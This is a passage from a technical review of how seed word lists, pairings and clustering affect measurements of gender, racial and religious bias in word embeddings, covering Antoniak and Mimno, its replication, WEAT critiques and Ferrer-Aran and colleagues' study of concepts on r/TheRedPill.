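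Another pair of lists gives roles for two racial groups, with "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless" for Black people and "manager", "executive", "redneck", "hillbilly", "leader" and "farmer" for white people. Antoniak and Mimno accept that a researcher may include such words on purpose to capture a stereotype. The researcher can then use the lists to test whether other words, such as names, lie closer to one stereotype or the other. But the lists cannot also represent the groups themselves, because any difference found between the groups would then be one that the researcher put there.

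### Six lists for women

To test how much the lists matter, Antoniak and Mimno trained SGNS models on 20 bootstrap samples of each of four collections:

- 8,888 *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 (7.2 million words)
- 28,472 Wikipedia articles (99 million words)
- 197,000 reviews of romance books from the website Goodreads (25 million words)
- 136,000 Goodreads reviews of history and biography (14 million words).

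They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. For each genre, they averaged the vectors of the unpleasant words and measured the cosine similarity between this average and each of six published lists of female words. The similarities were consistent across lists in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews. Depending on the list, the scholar would find either no significant difference between the genres or a much larger one.

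The six lists contain different kinds of words. Caliskan and colleagues used family words, pronouns and general words such as "woman". Another list includes "nun", "heroine", "actress" and "widow", and a third consists entirely of occupations, such as "nanny", "librarians" and "receptionist". The disagreement does not come from unlucky training runs, since all six lists went through the same models, or from relying on single words, since each list contains between 8 and 23. A longer list gives a steadier average for the kind of word it contains, but that average still covers only that kind of word.

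Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because a list of occupations associated with women measures something different from a list of pronouns, even if both are labeled "female". The comparison also has no male lists. A full bias score would subtract the similarity of a matching male list, which might cancel some of the variation. Similar variation also appeared in the Google News vectors, so small corpora are not the only cause.

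### Finding a bias direction with principal components

Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a single gender direction, which they obtained with principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It needs matched pairs of seed words, such as "she" and "he". For each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), the researcher finds the midpoint of the two vectors and takes the steps from the midpoint to each word. The steps have equal length and opposite directions:

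dᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ) / 2 and −dᵢ

The first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, that makes the sum of (dᵢ · v)² as large as possible. Its share of the total variation, or explained variance, is

Σ (dᵢ · v)² / Σ ‖dᵢ‖²

The share is close to 1 if all the pairs differ in the same way, but no component has a large share if each pair differs in its own way.

The way seed words are paired matters a good deal. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector records gender and the second records whether the word is about family. Let "she" be (0.4, 0), "he" (−0.4, 0), "mother" (0.4, 1) and "father" (−0.4, 1). If "she" is paired with "he" and "mother" with "father", as is usual, the step from each pair's midpoint to its first word is (0.4, 0), so the first principal component is the gender coordinate and explains all the variation. If "she" is instead paired with "father" and "mother" with "he",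 the steps are (0.4, −0.5) and (0.4, 0.5). Gender then contributes 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 to the total variation, and family contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The first component is now the family coordinate, which explains 61 per cent of the variation, and "mother" and "father" fall at the same end of it.

Antoniak and Mimno found that the pairing of seed words also affected the result in the *New York Times* models. With the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues in their usual order, one component dominated, and the words nearest its female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". When they shuffled the pairs, still matching each female word with a male one, no single component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" lay together at one end of a component.

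The direction from the original pairs also mixed gender with baseball. The words nearest its male end were "his" and "himself", followed by "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets, and the articles date from the baseball season. A target word could therefore score as masculine in this corpus because it occurs in baseball reports.

For social class, shuffling had the opposite effect, increasing the variance explained by the first component. The original pairs included "richest" with "poorest" and "luxury" with "cheap", while the shuffled pairs included "luxury" with "poorest" and "richest" with "inexpensive". Explained variance measures how similar the differences between paired words are, not what those differences are about, so the increase does not mean that shuffling gave a better measure of class. The shuffled pairs may share a difference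 in grammar or in the kind of thing the words describe, though Antoniak and Mimno do not establish the cause. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and of words about Christianity and Islam, were also sensitive to pairing, but shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

A researcher can avoid the pairing problem by averaging the differences, because their sum equals the sum of the female vectors minus the sum of the male vectors, however the words are paired. Principal component analysis does depend on the pairing, because it squares each difference, but it is still used. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) describes using the first principal component of 15 word pairs each for warmth and competence, two dimensions along which psychologists describe stereotypes. The pairs include "genuine" with "fake" and "able" with "unable". Words like these have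 no fixed partner in the way that "he" and "she" do, so a sensible test is to re-pair them and see whether the result changes.

### Coherence and the similarity of two lists

Antoniak and Mimno also wanted to know how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. Their coherence measure ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the direction, and then compares the average ranks R₁ and R₂ of the two lists:

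coherence = |R₁ − R₂|, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 words. If the career words have an average rank of 400 and the family words 9,600, the difference is 9,200, or 0.92 when divided by the vocabulary size. If the averages are 4,900 and 5,100, the result is 0.02, so the direction barely separates the two lists.

The scores below are averages over the 20 Wikipedia models. The direction here runs from the average vector of one list to the average vector of the other.

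| Lists | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.933 |
| "Asian" and "Caucasian" words | 0.910 |
| Female and male, everyday words | 0.909 |
| Female and male, including "countrywoman" and "manservant" | 0.375 |
| "Asian" and "Chinese" surnames | 0.110 |
| "Black" and "white" surnames | 0.050 |

The lowest score is so low because the lists of Black and white surnames share 19 of their 20 names. Only "Howard" and "Nelson" differ, so any difference in bias between the two groups would come from those two names. Fifteen of the 17 Chinese surnames are also on the Asian list. A researcher could find these overlaps by reading the lists, but one who copies them from someone else's code may not read them.

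Low coherence is a useful warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that two word lists are opposite ends of one idea. A list headed by "shop" and "restaurant" scored 1.000, after rounding, against one headed by "sports" and "soccer". The two lists are easy to separate, but they are not opposites.

Lists with similar meanings were generally hard to separate. Antoniak and Mimno built artificial lists from a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, which let them control for word frequency. They measured the similarity of two lists as the cosine between their average vectors. Across pairs of artificial lists in the Wikipedia models, similarity correlated with explained variance at −0.67, so it accounts for about 45 per cent of the differences in explained variance. When two lists have nearly the same average vector, the differences between paired words mostly reflect peculiarities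 of individual words, which point in many directions. The correlation excludes the published lists, whose word frequencies and parts of speech the researchers could not control.

A worse seed list can even explain more variance. Antoniak and Mimno compared two ways of representing race, one with first names and one with the lists of roles quoted above. The names were more similar to each other and explained less variance. A researcher who chose lists by explained variance alone would prefer the roles, although "criminal" and "executive" are easy to separate because they contain the stereotype.

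### What the replication found

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own from the paper's description, with help from Antoniak by email. They also read the 18 source papers and confirmed the table showing where the lists came from.

Most of the results held. The lists for women again produced inconsistent results for unpleasantness. The usual gender pairs separated male from female words, but the shuffled pairs did not. For example, "she" and "his" lay side by side on the shuffled direction. Shuffled pairs again sometimes explained more variance than the original ones. Coherence was again very high for career and family, and very low for overlapping lists of names.

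The link between similarity and explained variance was less general than the original paper suggests. Van der Togt and colleagues found a negative relationship in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* models, but in both sets of book reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive. Coherence, however, fell with similarity in all four collections. The relative positions of the race lists also varied from corpus to corpus, so a list's performance on Wikipedia is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

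The replication team could not reproduce the original paper's vocabulary sizes. They counted about 228,000 different words in Wikipedia, compared with 547,000 in the original, and note that the collection's official figure is much closer to theirs. The original paper was also inconsistent about how many times a word had to occur to be included, so the team tried minimums of 0, 10 and 100. The main results held despite these differences, so they probably do not depend on a detail of the original code. However, the replication used the same text collections, so it cannot show what results the seed lists would give in others.

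### Gender pairs and word forms

Gender should be the easiest case because English has obvious gendered word pairs. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs one at a time on the Google News vectors. They scored 320 professions with each pair and recorded whether each profession leaned male or female. They used the simple bias score, RIPA and the neighbourhood metric NBM, which Du and colleagues later compared across random seeds.

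| Scoring rule | Agreement between the ten pairs (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bias score | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| NBM | 0.29 | 71% |

If male and female leanings are about equally common, a kappa of 0.45 means that two gender pairs give opposite leanings for more than a quarter of the professions. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs under the simple score or RIPA, and fewer than 15 per cent did under NBM. With RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leaned male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man".

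The angles between the pairs' difference vectors make this less surprising. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference vectors of two pairs had an average cosine of 0.5. That is very high for word vectors, since the cosine between random differences averages zero, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If target words were spread evenly in all directions, two gender directions 60 degrees apart would give opposite signs to one in three of them (60/180).

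Capitalizing the seed words also changed the results. The Google News vectors include separate entries for "she" and "She". Under the simple score, results for the professions from the lowercase and capitalized versions of the pair "she" and "he" agreed with a kappa of 0.65. For "gal" and "guy", kappa was 0.03, perhaps because "Guy" is often a first name.

The form of the target word also mattered. With "she" and "he" as the seed words, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Across 230 professions, the average agreement between singular and plural was only 0.46 under the simple score. Writers may use the singular and plural in different contexts, so the vectors should differ somewhat. But few readers would expect a stereotype about surgeons to reverse in the plural.

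Zhang and colleagues then tested the gender pairs on words whose sex is known, using 13 pairs of animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", and checked whether each name leaned towards the correct sex. The best gender pairs reached a kappa of 0.54 with the simple score, or 20 correct answers out of 26. The average over the ten pairs was 0.42. For personality traits from a well-known psychological inventory of gender stereotypes, such as "compassionate" and "assertive", the average was only 0.17. "Mother" and "father" did best on these traits, at 0.45, while "girl" and "boy" did slightly worse than chance. A gender pair that sorts animal names by sex may therefore be useless for detecting stereotypes about character.

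The choice of pair also mattered more than the choice between two similar formulas, the simple score and RIPA. With the same pair, these two agreed on direction with an average kappa of 0.83, while NBM's agreement with both was just under 0.5. This is consistent with the poor agreement Du and colleagues found among the three rules, because Zhang and colleagues compared only the sign of each score, not its size.

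These results come from one trained model and apply to studies that use a single pair. Averaging all ten pairs gives one answer for each profession, which should be more stable than the answer from any one pair. But the average still depends on which pairs go into it, and a list of family words would give more weight to whatever distinguishes mothers from fathers.

Zhang and colleagues also reject analogies as evidence of bias. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the program subtracts the vector for "man" from that for "computer programmer", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the nearest word not already in the analogy. The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the subtraction and addition largely cancel out and the answer tends to be a word similar to "computer programmer". The same procedure completes "man is to apple as woman is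 to" with "apples". This is a good reason to distrust the famous answer to the first analogy, "homemaker", but the problem does not affect rankings of occupations, which don't use this search.

### Choosing words to get a result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how easily a researcher could get a chosen result from WEAT. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words with no obvious gender, and changed only the attribute words.

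| Attribute words | WEAT statistic | Effect size | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more male |
| woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more female |
| girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |

The contradiction between the first two rows is real, but the effect sizes and p-values exaggerate it. With one target word on each side, the effect size is the difference between two scores divided by half that difference, so it is always 2 or −2, however small the scores are. There are only two ways to divide the target words, so the larger statistic always gets a p-value of 0 and the smaller one 0.5. Writing "boyish" before "girlish" would therefore turn the inconclusive result into a significant one.

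WEAT tests with eight words on each side do not have this defect, because they allow thousands of divisions. But a researcher is still free to try several reasonable lists and report only the one that gave a significant result, and the p-value would not reflect the lists left out. Caliskan and colleagues limited this freedom by taking their lists from earlier psychological studies, so they could not have tuned the words to the embeddings. Any faults already in those lists would remain.

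Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA partly because they expected it to depend less on the choice of seed words. They argue that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" should have a negligible effect if the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector. When Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, the measured bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 professions. The argument holds when the difference vectors are nearly parallel, but in practice they often are not.

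The choice of seed words also limits the removal of bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting a bias direction makes a vector unbiased, but only with respect to the pairs that define the direction. A vector that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", or the reverse.

### Ways of checking a list

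One simple check is to leave out a seed word and see whether the others predict where it belongs. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, built 723 directions from sets of opposite adjectives, averaging about ten on each side. They removed one adjective at a time, rebuilt the direction from the rest, and checked whether the missing word lay towards its own side. A direction passed if the missing words from each side did so on average. With GloVe vectors, 503 of the 723 passed. The worst failures included "east" and "west", whose contexts are too similar for the vectors to separate. The other 30 per cent of directions failed this low standard even though the words came from a carefully edited dictionary database.

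Lucy and colleagues also warn against automatically expanding a list with a word's nearest neighbours. For example, "green" can mean the opposite of "experienced", but its neighbours include "red" rather than "inexperienced". Passing the test also doesn't establish what a score means. Health occupations lay close to words for "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people, not because writers think doctors are ill.

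People can check seed words directly. *SemAxis* (2018), which scores where words fall between pairs of opposites, used crowd workers to review the pairs. Their reviews helped remove errors such as "5" and "3" or "have" and "has".

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, instead compared the resulting scores with human ratings. They counted how often a direction put two words in the same order as the ratings did, where 50 per cent is chance. Ordinary seed words averaged 64 per cent with GloVe vectors. These seed words did well on the gender associations of professions (85 per cent) and first names (87 per cent), but worse than chance on the speed of sports (46 per cent). A list that looks reasonable can therefore fail, although common gender words do much better than most.

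Erk and Apidianaki then adjusted each direction to fit some of the ratings while keeping it close to the original seed words. On words whose ratings they had held back, the average rose to 80 per cent. The fifth of cases with the worst seed words gained 27 percentage points, while the fifth with the best gained less than 2. A direction fitted to the ratings alone, without seed words, could match even scrambled ratings perfectly, but it did little better than chance on new words. They acknowledge that when the method is used to measure social bias, the raters may be prejudiced themselves, so fitting a direction to their ratings could build that prejudice into the measure.

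Another option is to choose seed words by written rules. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) gives six rules for words that stand for a group. Each word must be a label for the group or its members, correctly spelled, unambiguous, free of stereotyped associations, not a compound such as "male developer", and not a personal name. A language model proposes words in several runs, a program removes those that never occur in the corpus, and people check the most relevant of the rest. Görge and colleagues use the lists to count mentions of groups in training text, but most of the rules would suit embeddings too.

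The rules would exclude "nurse" from the standard lists as a word for women, and "Mary" and "John" from the gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They might leave very few words for race, because many WEAT tests of racial bias use names, which the rules forbid, and the obvious alternatives, "black" and "white", are also colours. A researcher may have to accept an imperfect list and report its flaws. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* points to a similar trade-off, since curating a word list can make it less representative of the group it stands for.

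No rule identifies a single correct list of seed words, so Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to test several lists for the same idea. They also recommend tracing where the words came from, checking their frequency, part of speech and pairing, and publishing every list with the reasons for it. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) analysed individual words and found that results varied a great deal with the words chosen for the protected groups. It also found that the short lists in common use usually gave no strong grounds for claiming a systematic bias, even where a single summary number appeared to show one.

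Hand-picked lists are still common. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates artificial training text in Indian languages, used hand-picked Hindi word sets for WEAT, covering caste, gender, race, region and religion. If a researcher has no earlier list for comparison, a second person who has not seen the results could write one independently. If the two lists give opposite directions for a bias, training more models will not show which is right.

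## Grouping biased words into concepts

Word lists written in advance can miss the biases of a particular community. Ferrer and colleagues encountered this problem in r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum about sexual strategy whose members believe modern society puts men at a disadvantage. They trained a skip-gram model on 2.8 million comments (about 150 million words) from 2012 to 2018 and ran the usual WEAT tests for gender. Words for men lay closer to career words and words for women to family words (p = 0.013). They found no significant bias in the tests comparing mathematics and science with the arts (p = 0.411 and p = 0.366).

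The lists behind these results contain words such as "calculus", "NASA" and "sculpture", which people have little reason to use when they write about dating. The results therefore may not show that users of a forum known for its hostility to women hold one common stereotype but not two others. Ferrer and colleagues concluded that lists from other settings may not be much use for finding an online community's biases.

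They therefore reversed the procedure. The researcher supplies only the seed words for two groups, such as women and men. A program then searches the whole vocabulary for the words most biased towards each group and sorts those words into concepts. They grouped the words mainly because a list of several hundred separate words is hard to interpret. They called greater stability "a side benefit" and cited Antoniak and Mimno for the instability of single words.

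### From bias scores to labelled clusters

Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) developed their earlier method further in a follow-up paper, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*. They again give every word in the vocabulary a simple bias score, B(w), which is positive for words closer to the eight seed words for women than to the eight for men.

The first paper ranked words by this score alone, which let some very rare words reach the top. The follow-up combines the score with frequency to give what the researchers call salience:

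Sal(w) = [1 − (R(w) − 1) / (|V| − 1)] × [B(w) / max B]

R(w) is the word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most frequent word, |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary, and max B is the highest bias score of any word. The researchers wanted to focus on words the community uses often and avoid the instability of rare words. They used ranks instead of raw counts because counts differ so much that a few very common words would dominate. To find words biased towards men, the program swaps the two groups of seed words.

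The first paper gives the bias scores and ranks of several adjectives, which show how the formula works. The last column leaves out the division by max B, because dividing by it doesn't change the order of words within a gender.

| Word | Leans towards | Bias score | Occurrences | Frequency rank | Frequency factor | Score × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bumble | women | 0.245 | 648 | 8,778 | 0.85 | 0.209 |
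| casual | women | 0.224 | 6,773 | 1,834 | 0.97 | 0.217 |
| visionary | men | 0.265 | 100 | 22,815 | 0.62 | 0.164 |
| tactician | men | 0.229 | 29 | 38,426 | 0.36 | 0.082 |

"Bumble", a dating app that the software mislabelled as an adjective, falls below "casual", and "tactician" loses almost two thirds of its score. Yet the penalty for rarity is mild. "Visionary" keeps 62 per cent of its score despite occurring only 100 times in about 150 million words, even though *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* found that words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable.

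The program next keeps the nouns, verbs and adjectives whose salience is at least four standard deviations above the average. On r/TheRedPill, 216 words for women and 194 for men passed. Because the threshold depends on the corpus's own scores, the method will find some salient words in almost any large corpus. If bias scores followed a bell curve around zero and were unrelated to frequency, about 70 words in a vocabulary of this size would pass for each gender. The actual lists are about three times as long, so r/TheRedPill seems to have an unusually large number of strongly gendered words.

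K-means then sorts the words for each gender into clusters. The program places k centres at random, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The result depends on the starting positions and on k, so the researchers tried every possible number of clusters and 200 random starts. They kept the partition with the highest average silhouette score. For a single word the score is

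s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the word's average distance to the other words in its cluster and b is its average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the word would fit better elsewhere.

This procedure produced 93 clusters for women and 102 for men, averaging 2.32 and 1.90 words. The largest women's cluster had ten words and the largest men's had eight. The published average, standard deviation and maximum imply that at least a third of the men's clusters contain a single word. The first paper's clusters were larger because the researchers had set the number of clusters themselves, at 45 for each gender, or about one for every seven words.

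The follow-up then runs WEAT on every pairing of a women's cluster with a men's cluster, and keeps a cluster only if it differs significantly from every cluster on the other side. Because this involves many tests, the researchers set the p-value threshold with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so that no more than 10 per cent of the accepted results should be false. On r/TheRedPill every test passed, with p-values from 0.0012 to 0.015, so this step removed no clusters.

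Finally, each cluster receives a label from the UCREL Semantic Analysis System (USAS), which sorts English words into 21 broad fields and many narrower categories, such as "Power, organising" or "Judgement of appearance". The label is the most common category among the cluster's words. USAS doesn't recognise a lot of slang, which can leave a cluster without a category. In the first paper, such a cluster received the label of the nearest cluster that had one.

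In the follow-up, many clusters seem to have had no label. The published shares of the women's labels on r/TheRedPill (26.3, 12.3 and 7 per cent) fit a total of 57 clusters but not 93. When Ferrer-Aran and colleagues applied the method to the Google News vectors, they left 273 of the 508 women's clusters and 260 of the 552 men's clusters out of the label counts because those clusters had no label. Leaving out unlabelled clusters is most likely to remove a community's own slang, which the method was meant to capture.

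### What the labels showed

On r/TheRedPill, sexual relationships were the most common label for women, at 26.3 per cent of clusters, followed by clothes and appearance (12.3 per cent together) and objects (7 per cent). For men, a third of the labels were for personal names, 15.8 per cent for power, 14 per cent for violence and crime, and 10.5 per cent for warfare. The names are unsurprising, since men's names should lie close to "he" and "man" in almost any corpus. The other labels are consistent with earlier social research on the forum, which described its members as treating women as objects and men as competitors for power.

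The method also distinguished between communities. Ferrer and colleagues applied their first version to r/dating_advice, a forum on a similar subject that bans sexist remarks. On that forum, "Judgement of appearance", the third most common label for women on r/TheRedPill, was more common for men. Some of the clusters biased towards men were unflattering, such as "irresponsible, erratic, unreliable, impulsive". The most common label for women was "Quantities", which the researchers do not explain.

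Both papers used the Google News vectors as a check, because earlier WEAT studies had found gender biases there. The first version found 38 career clusters for men and 24 for women, 19 family clusters for men and 38 for women, and one arts cluster for men and four for women. This is the expected pattern, although some of the words are gendered by definition. In the follow-up, the women's clusters include "chairwoman" and "niece", and the men's include "dad" and "nephew". The evidence on science and mathematics was much weaker. The first version found one such cluster for men and none for women, out of 750 clusters for each gender, and the follow-up found three for men and one for women.

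Grouping can't correct a poor choice of seed words. On r/atheism, clusters about Islam often concerned warfare, violence, crime and named people, while almost half of those about Christianity had the label "Religion". Ferrer-Aran and colleagues suggest that the forum discusses Islam through people and news events and Christianity through theology. But the seed words for Islam include "emir", "sultan", "ayatollah", "turban" and "veil", while those for Christianity include "baptism", "salvation", "resurrection" and "trinity". Some of the contrast may come from these lists, because rulers and clothing occur in news about people and doctrines occur in theological arguments.

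### Retraining on random halves

To test stability, Ferrer and colleagues trained ten models of r/TheRedPill, each on a random half of the comments. They report that the most common labels differed in rank between women and men by similar amounts in all ten models, but give no figure for the agreement. They take the result as evidence that the community shared the biases.

They also varied the number of clusters, and the resulting partitions shared on average seven of their ten most common labels. When they raised the minimum number of occurrences for a word from 10 to 100, more than half the adjectives dropped out, but 19 of the 20 main labels still leaned towards the same gender. With a minimum of 1,000, only 13 of the 20 labels appeared, and 11 of those leaned the same way as before. This is evidence that the main labels did not depend on rare words.

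The follow-up gives a figure for agreement. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues trained four models for each of two forums, r/TheRedPill and r/atheism, again on random halves of the comments. From each model they took the set of labels found on more than 1 per cent of the clusters, and they compared it with the original model's set using the overlap coefficient:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

For r/TheRedPill, the average overlap with the original was 0.83 for both women and men. The paper calls the overlap for r/atheism large but gives no average. Labels for opposite groups overlapped little in all of the models. The researchers conclude that the method reduces many of the stability problems of word embeddings.

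They used the same measure to test how training settings affected the labels for r/TheRedPill. They tried context windows of three and five words instead of four, vectors of 100 and 300 numbers instead of 200, and 200 passes through the text instead of 100. Shortening the vectors to 100 numbers changed the labels most, while changing the window or adding passes made little difference. Lowering the salience threshold to two standard deviations also changed the labels considerably, because many more words entered the clusters. Using 100 or 300 random starts for k-means had little effect. In every case the labels for women and men remained clearly different.

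### What an overlap of 0.83 means

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set, so it is usually higher than Jaccard similarity. If one model has nine labels and another has 18 that include all nine, the overlap is 1 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.50. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.83 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.71.

Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce agreement this high. In the tests of training settings, each model had about 14 labels per gender. The first paper found 62 different labels among the men's clusters. If two models each picked 14 labels at random from those 62, they would share about three, an overlap of 0.23. The true chance level is higher because some labels are much more common than others, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.83.

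The coefficient does not account for how many clusters have each label. The 1 per cent filter hardly helps, since a single cluster is more than 1 per cent of 93. A label on one two-word cluster therefore counts as much as the label for sexual relationships, which covered about a quarter of the labelled clusters. The interpretation of r/TheRedPill depends on these shares, and the overlap could be 0.83 even if they had changed a good deal.

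The choice of samples also favours agreement, because the researchers compared each random half of the comments with the full corpus that contains it. Splitting the comments into two separate halves and comparing the two models directly would have been a stricter test. For a simple average, two such halves differ from each other by exactly twice as much as either differs from the whole. But random halves aren't an especially easy test by the standards of the field, since an average over a random half varies around the full result about as much as an average over a bootstrap sample.

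A bigger problem is that the researchers sampled single comments. The forum's 106,000 members wrote about 27 comments each, so nearly every active member and every long discussion will be present in every half. Antoniak and Mimno found that results look more stable when a program resamples sentences than when it resamples whole documents, and drawing comments, which average 53 words, is closer to drawing sentences. If a few hundred prolific members accounted for most of the sexual vocabulary, the labels would still appear in every half. Testing whether the community as a whole shares a bias would require leaving out members or whole discussions at random.

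The size of the corpus also helps. Half of r/TheRedPill still contains about 75 million words, several times as many as the largest collection in Antoniak and Mimno's experiment, so the single words may already have been fairly stable.

### Whether the clusters cause the stability

Neither Reddit paper reports how stable the single words were, so neither can show that grouping improved stability. A researcher could test this without training new models, by taking the models already trained on random halves and computing the agreement of the selected words, of the clusters and of the labels. If the word lists agreed at 0.80, the labels would add very little stability, whereas agreement of 0.30 would suggest that something in the later steps was keeping the results stable even though the selected words changed.

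Clustering is not an obvious remedy for this instability. The program selects words by their individual bias scores before grouping them, so a group's bias has no effect on which words are chosen, and an unstable word can enter or leave the list as easily as it would without clusters. Averaging the scores of several words can reduce random variation under some conditions, but it has no effect on a cluster of one word, and the clusters on r/TheRedPill contain only about two words on average.

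Broad labels can produce stability by themselves. Suppose that 15 clusters have the label for sexual relationships, and each independently has a one in two chance of disappearing when the model is retrained on other comments. The label will be missing from only about one model in 33,000, even though about half of its clusters disappear each time. A label with only one cluster will be missing half the time. A researcher could get the same benefit by skipping k-means and looking up the USAS category of each selected word directly. This would also be a good control, because any additional stability with clusters would come from the clustering.

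Comparing labels is still reasonable when the claim is about a shared idea rather than particular words. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues want to know which ideas a community associates with women or men, not the exact score of "flirty". If one model selects "flirty" and "seductive" and another selects "flirtatious" and "sensual", a word-by-word comparison shows no agreement, although a social scientist would draw the same conclusion from both.

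The drawback of grouping is that a label can stay the same when the finding changes. On r/TheRedPill, "Evaluation: Good/bad" was the fourth most common label for women and the second most common for men in the first paper. That result would stay the same if words of contempt replaced all the words of praise. Similarly, "Judgement of appearance" covers both "pretty" and "ugly". The researchers partly address this by also ranking clusters by their average sentiment, but these scores can also fail to reflect how people use the words. The cluster around "casual" scored as positive, though members used its words to discuss having casual relationships with as many women as possible. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues say that a person must read the clusters in context.

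### Significance tests on words chosen for their bias

The WEAT filter makes the clusters look better supported statistically than they are. A word enters the women's list because it lies closer to the seed words for women than to those for men, and the test then checks for that same difference, so the selection already determines the result.

Suppose 60,000 words have no real association with gender and their scores are random numbers from a bell curve. The 200 highest scores will all be at least 2.7 standard deviations above the average. A test that treated each of these words as chosen in advance would give every one a p-value below 0.004. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for the number of clusters tested, but not for the tens of thousands of words the program searched to find them.

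The size of the clusters raises another doubt, because the usual WEAT procedure cannot produce p-values near 0.001 with one target word on each side. The researchers must have redivided something other than the target words, presumably the 16 seed words. If so, the p-value shows whether the seed words for each gender give consistent results for a cluster. It doesn't show that the cluster would appear in other comments. It would be fairer to select words in one half of the corpus and test them in a model trained on the other half.

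Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, took the selection into account. Users of their program don't have to specify which social groups to examine. The program uses k-means to sort a list of American first names into 12 groups, which turn out to differ by gender, age and ethnic background. It also sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. For each group of names, it then picks the three words in each category most strongly associated with the group. For the group that included Janice, Jeanette and Mattie, the occupations were "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman".

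To calculate a p-value, the program applies the same random rotation to all the word vectors and leaves the name vectors unchanged. This preserves the distances among the words and among the names but removes any real relationship between words and names. The program then selects the three best words for each group again and records their score. After 10,000 rotations, the p-value is the share of rotations with a score at least as high as the original. Because every rotation repeats the search, a high score that comes only from searching through many words will not look significant.

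The researchers asked American crowd workers to match each set of three words to the group of names that society would stereotypically associate with it. The workers evaluated the 12 strongest tests for each of three ready-made embeddings.

| Embedding | Significant associations | Workers' top choice matched | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText, web text | 160 | 80% | 38% |
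| GloVe, web text | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The workers chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have matched roughly one time in eight. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that many of the associations reflect known stereotypes. Agreement was weakest for GloVe, which had the largest number of significant associations. Some of those could be quirks of the embedding, or the workers may not have known the stereotypes. The names were difficult, since only 37 per cent of workers passed a qualifying test on them.

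The rotation test still covers only one trained model. It shows that the names and words in that model are associated more strongly than expected by chance, but not whether "homemaker" would remain among the top three words after retraining. Swinger and colleagues also warn that their method misses groups without distinctive first names. It found no group of Asian-American first names, although a largely Asian group appeared when they used surnames instead.

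### Larger clusters

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, used far larger clusters. From the GloVe vectors used in the original WEAT study, they took the 1,000 most frequent words that leaned towards women with an effect size of at least 0.50 and a p-value below 0.05, and the same number for men. They divided each list into 11 clusters of about 91 words each and labelled the clusters by hand. They chose the number 11 using the elbow method, which adds clusters until each additional one brings little improvement.

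The women's clusters included beauty, fashion, cooking, health and two kinds of sexual content. The men's included technology, engineering, religion, sports and war. Losing a few words would barely change a 91-word cluster, so these themes should depend less on individual words than the two-word clusters on r/TheRedPill. But the researchers used a ready-made embedding and did not test this by retraining it. They also did not adjust the p-value threshold for the thousands of words they tested, so some words probably entered the lists by chance.

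Large clusters can also form around capitalisation rather than meaning. The main difference between the two sexual clusters is that one contains capitalised words and the other lower-case words. Caliskan and colleagues explain that capitalised words are more common in the titles and headings of web pages. Sports also appear twice, once mainly in lower case and once with capitalised team and city names. A researcher who measured a theme's importance by counting clusters could therefore count the same theme twice.

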